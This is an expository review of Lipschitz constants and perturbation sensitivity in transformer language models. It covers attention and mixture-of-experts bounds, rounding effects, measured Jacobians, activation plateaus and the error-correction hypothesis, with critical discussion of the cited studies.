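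Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, tighten the square-root bound for unmasked attention to ‖V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖), which gives 30 and 300 in place of 39 and 387. They also prove a bound on the local constant at a given input X:

‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖).

P is the matrix of attention weights, pᵢ holds the weights at position i, and the last factor is the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian at that position. Yudin and colleagues show that this norm is at most a(1 − a + b), where a and b are the two largest weights. The bound is 0.5 when two tokens share the weight equally, about 0.02 when one token has 99% and another 1%, and 0.01 when 100 tokens have 1% each. Attention can therefore be steepest where a position divides its weight between two tokens, and is much less steep where it focuses on one or averages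 over many.

The bound was tighter than earlier bounds in all heads and layers of ViT-L, an image model, across 5,000 images of 196 tokens each. This advantage may not carry over to long texts. ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, so the bound can grow faster than √n. The bound also uses the maximum over positions, so one position with evenly split weight is enough to raise it.

The bounds so far are for one head, and combining heads adds another factor. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives a rule for concatenating the outputs of several functions of the same input. The square of the combined constant is at most the sum of the squares of the individual constants. Twelve heads with constant 1 therefore have a combined constant of at most √12, or about 3.5, before the matrix that mixes their outputs is applied.

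### A finite constant for dense transformers

A dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, is Lipschitz on bounded input vectors if ε is above 0 and the number of tokens is fixed. Under these conditions, every layer receives bounded inputs and produces bounded outputs. As Kim and colleagues note, a continuously differentiable function is always Lipschitz on a closed and bounded box. The norm of its Jacobian is continuous, so it reaches a maximum on the box, and this maximum bounds the Lipschitz constant. ReLU has a corner but is still Lipschitz. Each layer therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, and so does the whole network.

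If the model normalizes with ε above 0 before every attention and MLP layer, each residual block is Lipschitz on all inputs, including unbounded ones. The normalization is Lipschitz everywhere, and its outputs lie in a bounded region where attention, squared ReLU and gated units are Lipschitz too. By the addition rule, the block remains Lipschitz when the residual connection is added. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' theorem, which is about attention without normalization.

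The resulting number can be extremely large. For example, with 12 masked attention layers of one head each, 768 coordinates, 100 tokens, gains of 1, no offsets, ε = 10⁻⁵ and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, Castin and colleagues' bound is about 13,400 for each attention layer. Normalization multiplies this by up to 316, which gives about 4.2 million per block and more than 10⁷⁹ for all 12, without counting the MLP layers. The calculation assumes that every normalization layer is at its steepest, with nearly zero variance in the residual stream, and that the most-stretched directions of all the layers align.

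The bound also applies only between texts of the same length, because a text with one more token is a point in a different space. It applies to "the film is now good" and "the film is not good", but not to "the film was good" and "the film was not good".

### Where outputs can jump

Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the common design, in which the router computes a linear score for every expert, keeps the k highest, and weights those experts' outputs using a softmax over the k scores.

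As long as the same k experts win, the output changes continuously. At a boundary, the lowest-scoring chosen expert, i, ties with the best unchosen expert, j. Because their scores are equal there, expert j takes over exactly the weight g that expert i had, and the output jumps by

g · ‖Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x)‖,

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the two experts' outputs. Expert i has the lowest score among the k chosen, so g is at most 1/k. Unless the two experts happen to agree at that point, the jump keeps its size however small the step across the boundary, and the ratio of output change to input change has no limit. A layer like this has no Lipschitz constant, even on bounded inputs.

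Small changes to the router's weights can cause jumps too. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example in which two experts always output 1 and −1, and the router has a single parameter θ. Mixing both experts gives ½θ² sin(x/θ), which is Lipschitz in θ. Using only the higher-scoring expert gives the sign of sin(x/θ), which switches increasingly often as θ approaches 0. Two routers with almost equal θ can then choose different experts for half of all inputs.

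The boundaries have zero volume, so a random input almost never lies exactly on one, but it can still lie close to one. Tran Huu and colleagues give the example of the rational numbers, which have total length zero on the number line although every number is arbitrarily close to one of them. They bound the share of a ball of radius R that lies within a small distance δ of a tie between two experts. With 4,096 coordinates and 64 experts, the main term of their bound is about 100,000 · δ/R, so the bound is informative only when δ is less than about a hundred-thousandth of R. The true share may be much smaller, because the bound counts every pair of experts and most pairs aren't near the cutoff for selection. Real activations also aren't spread evenly through a ball.

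They also model random disturbances of the input as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The path eventually crosses a boundary, and with probability 1 it first crosses at a tie between just two experts. By the time the typical movement towards the nearest boundary equals the starting distance from it, the path has at least a 32% chance of having crossed a boundary.

Tran Huu and colleagues showed a jump in a trained four-layer image classifier with 32 experts, four of them active at a time. When they moved an input across a boundary in smaller and smaller steps, the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They had deliberately picked an input with a large jump, so the experiment confirms that jumps exist but doesn't show their usual size. A large language model may also behave differently.

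The jumps come from dropping an expert while it still has weight. *ReMoE* (2024) avoids this by using ReLU to set the weights, so an expert's weight reaches zero before the router drops it. Tran Huu and colleagues get the same effect by phasing experts in gradually near a tie.

Top-k sparse attention has the same weakness. In some models, each position attends only to the k tokens with the highest scores, which saves computation on long texts. When two tokens tie for last place, a tiny change in the input can replace one token's value vector with the other's. If the model selects tokens by their attention scores, the replaced token has the smallest weight of the k, so the attention output jumps by at most 1/k times the distance between the two value vectors. With k = 2,000, that is 0.05% of the distance, while the output of a router that uses two experts can jump by up to half the distance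 between the swapped experts' outputs. If the model selects tokens with a separate scoring function that takes less compute, the 1/k limit no longer holds, because a token that only just qualifies can have a large attention weight.

Rounding makes every model jump, including dense ones, because computers store numbers at limited precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, spaces numbers 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 2 apart between 256 and 512. A tiny change in a value can therefore have no effect or move the stored number by a whole step. A Lipschitz bound K for the exact function then holds only with an allowance for rounding,

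‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ + δ,

where δ is now the largest combined rounding error at the two inputs. In a dense model, higher precision makes δ smaller. In a model with top-k routing, a rounding error in the scores can change which expert wins a near-tie, so a very small error can cause a full-sized jump.

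## How large are the constants in trained language models?

Published figures for the sensitivity of trained models are of three kinds, which can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same model. A proven upper bound is calculated from the weights and holds for every input in a stated set. A local constant is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at one real input. A sampled ratio is the distance the output moves after a small change to an input, divided by the size of that change.

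In exact arithmetic, the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as any local constant or sampled ratio from the same set of inputs. In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore bound it from below by the largest local constant in a sample and from above by the product of the layers' constants.

A sampled ratio can come very close to the true constant. Nair slightly changed the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B computed for everyday reasoning questions, then applied softmax. The ratios reached 0.4999 and 0.4995, just below softmax's true constant of 1/2. But for a whole network, small random changes to the input usually miss the steepest direction. If the input has d dimensions and the Jacobian has singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, the average squared ratio for such a change is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/d. A Jacobian that stretches one direction out of 4,096 by a factor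 of 640 and maps the rest to zero gives a typical ratio of only 10.

### Why proven bounds explode with depth

If the attention or MLP layer φ in each residual block x + φ(x) has constant 1, the bound doubles at every block, by the addition and composition rules. After 48 blocks (24 attention and 24 MLP), it is 2⁴⁸, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The table shows the same calculation for other constants and depths.

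| Constant of each φ | 24 blocks | 48 blocks | 96 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 97 | 9,400 |
| 0.5 | 17,000 | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 8.0 × 10²² | 6.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

These bounds are exact if every block stretches the same direction. For example, if φ(x) = x in all 48 blocks, the network multiplies distances by 2⁴⁸. If instead the stream has 48 coordinates and each block doubles a different one, every φ still has constant 1 and the bound is still 2⁴⁸, but the network only doubles its input, so its constant is 2.

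Normalization makes the proven bound larger, because the bound must hold where normalization is steepest, which adds a factor of 316 if ε = 10⁻⁵. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) uses a limit of this kind on normalization's steepness to prove a finite end-to-end bound for a transformer that normalizes before every layer. If each layer has constant 1 on its normalized input, the bound per block rises from 2 to about 317, and the bound for 48 blocks is about 10¹²⁰.

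A transformer without normalization needs a different calculation, since nothing resets the size of its activations. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) starts from embeddings whose coordinates have a root-mean-square of at most 1 and uses the weight norms to limit the size of the activations at each layer. Attention is steeper for larger inputs, so each attention layer's Lipschitz bound depends on these limits. Combining the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network, which is 10²⁶⁴ for one of the paper's trained models.

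### Finding the spectral norm without writing down the Jacobian

A local constant is much cheaper to compute than a useful proven bound, but the Jacobian itself is often too large to store. For an attention layer with 100 tokens of 768 coordinates each, it has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or 5.9 billion entries. The power method finds its spectral norm using only products of the Jacobian with vectors:

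1. Choose a random vector v of length 1, with one coordinate for each coordinate of the input.
2. Compute u = Jv, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find gradients.
4. Rescale w to length 1, use it as the new v, and repeat.

Automatic differentiation software computes both products with about as much computation as running the layer a few times. The length of Jv approaches the spectral norm because each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the direction that J stretches most comes to dominate v. If a matrix triples one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, and v starts with equal parts of each, the first three estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998.

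If the two largest singular values are nearly equal, the method takes a long time to find the right direction, but this hardly affects the estimate, because the matrix stretches vectors in either direction by almost the same amount. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, since the matrix stretches no vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm.

### Attention layers on real text

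In 2024, Castin and colleagues used the power method to compute local Lipschitz constants for single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019 with 12 attention layers each. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten passages from *Alice in Wonderland* or from news stories, recorded the vectors entering an attention layer, and computed the layer's constant at those vectors. They left out the normalization before the layer and the residual connection around it.

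In BERT, with and without a mask, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. At that rate, going from 2 tokens to 100 multiplies the constant by 2.7, compared with 7 at the worst-case rate of √n. Inputs constructed with one token at one point and all the others at another did produce √n growth. In BERT, the constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text. In the random GPT-2, they had to be 100 units long, but normalization in that model produces vectors of length 27.7, so these inputs can never reach its attention layers.

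An appendix to the paper omits the final square root in the power method, which would make every reported value the square of the correct one. The plotted values probably include the root, because those for the constructed inputs grew at the rate the theory predicts.

The pretrained GPT-2 was an exception. Its local constant could grow faster than √n on real text, because the average length of its token vectors depends on the number of tokens, n. Castin and colleagues trace this dependence to the model's learned position vectors. The faster growth doesn't contradict their theorem, which gives √n growth for vectors of a fixed maximum length.

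Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, also found growth faster than n^(1/4). They ran 50 rounds of the power method on the attention layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. The spectral norm exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly in proportion to √n. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply the norm by 10 at this rate and by about 3 at the n^(1/4) rate, so the BERT result is a poor guide to long texts in newer models.

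Jaca and colleagues attribute the stretching to changes in the attention weights, arguing that averaging with fixed weights cannot lengthen a perturbation more than the value and output matrices do. This is true at each position, but not for all positions together, because moving one token that every position attends to can produce √n growth even with fixed weights. Their measurement doesn't separate this growth from stretching caused by changes in the weights.

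### MLP layers and whole blocks

Jaca and colleagues computed the MLP Jacobians exactly, one token at a time. The spectral norm exceeded 1 throughout the network and rose towards the last layers. The average squared stretching of a random direction also exceeded 1, except in the first few layers. So an MLP layer in this model usually lengthens a perturbation in a typical direction, as well as in the steepest one. Jaca and colleagues found similar results in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

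They also sent small finite perturbations of one token through the complete network, including the normalization and residual connections. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle, and shrank in the last layers. Making the initial perturbation ten times larger made it almost exactly ten times larger in the middle layers, as a Jacobian predicts. This proportionality broke down for very small perturbations, where 16-bit rounding set a minimum size.

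Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) studied the larger models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed the exact Jacobian of each layer's attention and MLP blocks combined, at activations from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In Llama's first five layers, the largest singular value was about a million times the smallest. This ratio fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rose to between 100,000 and a million in the late layers. The ratio measures how unevenly a layer stretches different directions. It does not determine the spectral norm, which could be 10 or 10,000 when the ratio is a million.

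Each activation went through the layer alone, as if the text had one token. The token's attention weight on itself is then 1, so attention reduces to multiplication by fixed matrices. This removes the term that makes attention steep, and the results provide little evidence about how perturbations spread between tokens.

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and used effective rank to measure how evenly the product stretches different directions. Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. It equals 4,096 if the product stretches all 4,096 directions equally and 1 if only one direction has any effect. The effective rank was 6.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. For OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after, so training produces most of this concentration.

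The effective rank doesn't support their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, because it depends only on how much directions stretch relative to one another. If one direction stretches by a factor of 1,000 and the other 4,095 keep their length, the effective rank is about 1.06, although no direction has shrunk. The product also uses each layer's average Jacobian over the 1,000 passages. If one passage's Jacobian doubles a direction and another's doubles and reverses it, the two cancel in the average, so the product may not describe any single passage.

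### From the embeddings to the final layer

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports singular values for the Jacobian of Llama-3.1-8B from the embedding to the final vector, just before the matrix that scores the next token. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest was 615.3, the second largest 386.9, the fiftieth 31.1 and the smallest close to zero. A small move of the embedding in a random direction would typically move the final vector between about 12 and 53 times as far.

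The model has 64 residual blocks, so the doubling calculation would give it a bound of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ even if each φ had constant 1. The true constant lies between 615 and any upper bound proved from the actual weights, and a measurement at a single prompt does little to narrow this range. Islam and colleagues call the prompt typical but do not report how the figure varies across prompts. They describe the space they perturbed as 4,096-dimensional, which is the size of one token's embedding in this model, so the figure probably covers changes at only one position. Changing the embeddings at all positions at once could give a larger figure.

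No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind across many prompts for any current open-weight model, or any at all for the largest ones.

Their experiments also show that rounding error can push a sampled ratio above the true local constant. The calculation divides the rounding error by the length of the step, so an error of 10⁻⁵ over a step of 10⁻¹⁰ can add 100,000 to the ratio. A small finite step along one singular direction gave a ratio above 900, although no direction stretches by more than 615.3. When they averaged the outputs over 10 slightly shifted copies of each input, the estimate fell to about 600, and it stayed there with more copies.

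With still smaller steps, the ratios between neighbouring points averaged 3.8 million on one set of 100 prompts and 8.8 million on another, while the median was exactly zero. The median was zero because most steps were too small to change the stored numbers, and the averages were large because a few steps caused a jump that was divided by a tiny distance. These ratios reflect 32-bit arithmetic and aren't lower bounds on the constant of the exact function.

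### Sensitivity after quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Xu and colleagues measured what this does to the sensitivity of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The output they considered is the loss, which is larger when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Because the loss is a single number, its Jacobian is a gradient, and they measured the length of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding.

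The gradient was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens in the original model, but much larger for a few. Sensitivity rose as the number of bits fell. At 3 bits the gradients were noticeably larger, even though quantization had barely affected accuracy. Xu and colleagues mostly report the average gradient. It follows a similar trend to the largest gradient but is much smaller, so it is a very weak lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

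A loss gradient can be larger without the activations being more sensitive. For one prediction, the gradient is Jᵀ(p − e), where J is the Jacobian of the next-token scores, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The length of p − e is at most about 0.014 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and at least 0.5 if it gives 0.5. A quantized model that gives the correct token a lower probability can therefore have a much larger gradient with the same J.

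Xu and colleagues found another problem with measuring gradients at the embeddings when they trained small models in 16-bit and 1.58-bit versions. These gradients were almost identical in the two versions, but the gradients in the early and middle layers were much larger in the 1.58-bit version. They conclude that the embedding gradient is unreliable here, though they used the same measure for LLaMA-2.

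To test whether the lost smoothness matters, the researchers changed a 2-bit quantization method to also help preserve the original gradients. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 46.0% to 46.7%, compared with 62.0% for the unquantized model. Either most of the accuracy loss has other causes, or the changed method restores only a small part of the smoothness.

### Sensitivity relative to the residual stream

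A figure such as 615 depends on the scale of the model's vectors. Suppose we multiply all the embeddings, and the output of every attention and MLP layer, by ten. The residual stream becomes ten times longer at every depth. Normalization removes this factor before each layer and before the final scores, so the predictions stay the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε. But a given change in the final vector now requires a ten times larger change in the embedding, so the constant falls from 615 to 61.5.

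Relative sensitivity removes this dependence on scale:

‖J(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Relative sensitivity is the largest percentage change in the output per 1% change in the input, for small changes. If the embedding had length 1 and the final vector had length 100, a constant of 615 would mean a relative sensitivity of 6.15. It would still be 6.15 after the rescaling.

The correction matters most when comparing layers, because the residual stream usually grows with depth as each block adds a vector to it. If a stream starts with length 1 and 48 blocks each add a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the current stream, its final length is √49 = 7. If all the added vectors point in the same direction as the stream, its final length is 49.

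Because of normalization, a perturbation's effect on the next layer depends on its size relative to the stream. Jaca and colleagues write out the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which removes the part of a perturbation that points along the stream and divides the rest by the stream's root-mean-square size. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and gains of 1, a perpendicular change of length 0.1 becomes about 6.4 after normalization if the stream has length 1, but 0.9 if it has length 7. In their experiment, a perturbation keeps the same absolute size through the middle layers, so if the stream grows, the perturbation has less effect on the input to each successive layer.

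Fernando and Guitchounts's results fit this account. They subtracted the residual connection's contribution, the identity matrix, from each layer's Jacobian and divided the size of the remainder by the size of the full Jacobian. This ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, so the late layers change a perturbation less relative to what the residual connection carries through.

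Relative sensitivity can also be misleading. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of a vector of length 100 that is the same for every text and a vector of length 1 that differs between texts. A change of length 1 is about 1% of the total length, but it can replace everything that distinguishes one text from another. Dividing the change by the typical distance between the activations of different texts, instead of by the length of the stream, avoids this problem.

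## How do language models respond when their activations are moved?

A Jacobian measured on an unmodified prompt describes only very small changes to an activation. To see what larger changes do, researchers replace an activation inside a running model:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual-stream vector at the last token, after an early layer. Call this vector A.
2. Choose a direction, either at random or towards the activation B of another prompt.
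3. Run the prompt again, but put a vector some distance from A in A's place.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and record how far the output has moved.
5. Repeat this for many distances and plot the change in output against the distance moved.

When an activation in a trained language model is moved further and further in one direction, the output of the remaining layers often changes little at first and then changes steeply. Researchers call the initial range, where the output changes little, an activation plateau. If the remaining layers were a linear map, the change in output would be proportional to the distance moved.

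### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran 10-token web texts through the small version of GPT-2 and rotated each activation at one layer in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves a vector by 0.68 times its own length. Activations at this layer typically have length 56, so this is a move of about 38 units, compared with a typical distance of about 50 between the activations of two unrelated texts.

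They also started from artificial vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. When they moved these vectors, the output began to change immediately. Plateaus therefore surround the activations that text produces and aren't a general property of the space.

Part of the flatness comes from how they measured the output. They mostly plotted the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5. Raising one token's score by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125, and raising it by 1 gives about 0.12, so making the change ten times larger makes the divergence nearly a hundred times larger. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found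 a step-like divergence curve even when they moved the activation in a straight line after the last layer, with no layers left to create a plateau.

They therefore measured the Euclidean distance between final-layer activations instead. With this measure, the curve began with a sloping line instead of a flat one, but the slope was still lower around real activations than around artificial ones. On paths between two real activations, the steepest point usually lay between 30% and 70% of the way along.

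### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, also used Euclidean distance, and tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the activation after the first layer with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and computed

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F is the rest of the model. They then divided each curve by its final value, d(1).

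When the two prompts ended differently, as in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the curve for Qwen2-0.5B was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space is divided into stable regions with sharp boundaries. When the last words were similar, such as "mist" and "dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they interpreted as meaning that both prompts lie in one region. This is weak evidence, because dividing by d(1) removes the size of the output change. Untrained models, which they take to have no stable regions, also gave nearly straight lines.

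The effects of training and size are clearer. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the median curve grew sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger models. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Similar regions appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Where in the network plateaus arise

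The plateaus form gradually across layers. In GPT-2 Large, the curve becomes flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with each layer that the moved activation passes through. Fixing every MLP layer's output at its average over the path removes the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs has little effect. The MLP Jacobians are also largest at the boundary between plateaus. But these experiments move only the last token's activation, which earlier positions cannot attend to, so they provide little evidence about how attention spreads a change through a text.

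A mild distortion repeated at every layer can produce a sharp boundary. Suppose t is the fraction of the path from A to B that a point has covered, and each layer moves the point from t to 3t² − 2t³. The slope of this curve is 0 at both ends and peaks at 1.5 in the middle, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. After three layers, a point that started 20% of the way along is only 0.3% of the way along, and after ten layers the slope in the middle is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

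Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar build-up in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation along a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output changed at each point. They used speed because the output can change while staying the same distance from where it started. Over several layers, the speed was low near each natural activation and high between them, forming a barrier. Pairs of artificial activations mostly had no barrier. A natural pair had a higher barrier than an artificial pair in about 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation. Over a single layer, the speeds around natural and artificial activations did not differ significantly.

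Artificial activations also tended to become shorter as they passed through a layer, while natural ones grew. After more layers, the artificial ones grew at the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model corrects errors, but a vector's growth rate can return to normal without the vector recovering the information it should carry.

### The error-correction hypothesis

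One explanation for plateaus starts from how models might represent concepts. Many researchers think that each concept, or feature, is a direction in activation space, and that a model has more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this arrangement superposition and shows it in small networks. In one, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

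Superposition causes interference. If one of the five features is active with strength 1, measuring along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, although neither neighbour is active. A layer can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.5 from each measurement and applying a ReLU. The neighbours then become 0 and the active feature keeps a value of 0.5. A small disturbance that raises a neighbour's measurement from 0.31 to 0.45 does not change that neighbour's output.

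*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs deep networks that use such error-correction layers to stop interference from building up. A network with d neurons per layer can then simulate a circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 262,000 for d = 4,096.

Heimersheim and Mendel used this theory to explain plateaus. A random move of length r in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only r/64 along any one feature, so it may stay below every threshold. A move directly along one feature would cross that feature's threshold much sooner. They tested this by comparing moves towards other real activations with moves towards artificial ones, and found that the output changed sooner for the real ones.

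This result did not hold up well. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving from A towards B also subtracts A, and that removing the original activation has a large effect of its own. When they instead moved A along the difference between two other activations, using about 2 million tokens, the gap between real and artificial directions nearly disappeared. It isn't obvious why the subtraction created a gap, since both of the original directions included it. Still, Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the original result.

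### Testing single features against mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a model is more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of them. They made this comparison because greater sensitivity to some directions can't establish error correction. An ordinary matrix also stretches some directions more than others.

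They estimated "contrastive" feature directions by averaging the difference in activations between paired prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33, for 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated layer 2 activations towards each direction in a pair and towards mixtures of the two. They recorded how far they had rotated when the second-to-last layer's activation had moved by a set amount, and took the median over 30 short web texts.

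Let a₁ and a₂ be the distances needed along each direction alone, and let x and y be the components of a mixed move that just reaches the threshold. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(x/a₁)ᵖ + (y/a₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, these points form an ellipse and mixtures have no disadvantage, but at higher p a mixture has to go further. When a₁ = a₂, an equal mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction. This factor rises from 1 at p = 2 towards 1.41 as p grows, and in that limit each feature has an independent threshold. The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean exponents.

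| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| From a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a few directions from a long learned list | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO, chosen to change later activations as much as possible | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
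| Greatest variation across texts (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across all the models, layers and output measures tested, the mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

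An exponent p above 2 matters because with p = 2 the response depends on a quadratic form, which has no more independent sensitive directions than the residual stream has coordinates, so it can't favour every feature if there are more features than coordinates. Jacobians can't detect this preference. For a small enough move v, the output of any differentiable map moves by about ‖Jv‖, whose square is a quadratic form, so p is 2 unless Jv is zero.

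The measured effect is small, however, since an equal mixture of contrastive directions has to go only about 6% further than a single one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is larger because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a two-layer toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, which corresponds to 12% to 15% extra distance. When the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. This makes their argument plausible, but the toy network's weights are random, and only two scaling factors and a sparsity setting were tuned, so its exponents are weak evidence of the size of the effect in language models. In preliminary work, they also found directions with high exponents that didn't behave like features.

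### Other explanations for plateaus

Training may make a model robust around its most common activations, whether or not the model stores features in superposition. This would explain why plateaus appear during training and surround real activations. This explanation gives no reason to expect mixtures to need a longer move than single features, but it doesn't rule this out.

Alternatively, real activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the model may move activations that are off the surface back towards it. A random move would mostly point away from the surface, so later layers would undo much of it. If the surface were flat near A, mixing two directions along it would give another direction along it, and p should be close to 2. The higher exponents would require the surface to curve or split into branches near A. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim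 accept both robustness and such a surface as possible explanations for plateaus.

A model could also damp disturbances without treating features specially. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in most of the open models it examined. This happens without any outside disturbance, and nobody has shown that it produces plateaus.

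Researchers also disagree about whether small trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a test in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 features. One analysis concluded that the usual training method mostly exploits a quirk of the task, while another found that training with a heavier penalty on large errors does lead to computation in superposition.

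The evidence that plateaus exist is much stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Heimersheim co-authored most of the plateau studies, but Finlayson and colleagues, a separate team, found similar regions in newer models. The results on mixtures favour the error-correction hypothesis, but they come from one study, and the effect was small.

### Rounding makes a different kind of step

Islam and colleagues found jumps caused by rounding in Llama-3.1-8B with 32-bit numbers. These jumps also give a curve with flat stretches and steep steps, but on a far smaller scale. On one prompt, an embedding could move by only about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ on average before any stored digit of the output changed. This distance was similar in all 4,096 directions they tested, although the Jacobian stretches some of them by a factor of hundreds and others by almost nothing.

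With steps of 0.1, the directions that the Jacobian stretches most again had the largest effect. The flat stretches appeared at larger steps with bfloat16 and only at smaller steps with 64-bit numbers. Rounding can't explain learned plateaus, because untrained models also round their numbers but have nearly straight curves. The plateau in GPT-2 was also about 38 units long, roughly 400 billion times as long as the average flat stretch in Llama.

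Rounding can still change an answer when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tested a grid of embeddings within 10⁻⁸ of it in each direction. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points.

### Average slope and peak slope

Suppose an activation moves along a path of length 10 and the output changes by 1 in total, always in the same direction. If 0.9 of the change happens within a stretch of length 0.1, the slopes are:

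| Part of the path | Length | Change in output | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole path | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Boundary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Plateaus | 9.9 | 0.1 | About 0.01 |

If the slope is constant within each part, the Lipschitz constant along this path is 9. This matches the slope at the boundary but is about 900 times the slope along the other 99% of the path. The constant would allow the output to change by 90 over the whole path, but it actually changes by 1.

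Measurements can easily miss the boundary. If we test the slope at 100 random points on the path, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the steep stretch, in which case the largest slope we find is 0.01. Fifty evenly spaced points, as Janiak and colleagues used, are about 0.2 apart, so even if the whole jump falls between two of them, the steepest measured slope is only about 4.4. Local constants at real prompts miss boundaries more systematically if real activations lie on plateaus, because their Jacobians then come from the parts of the space where the model is least sensitive.

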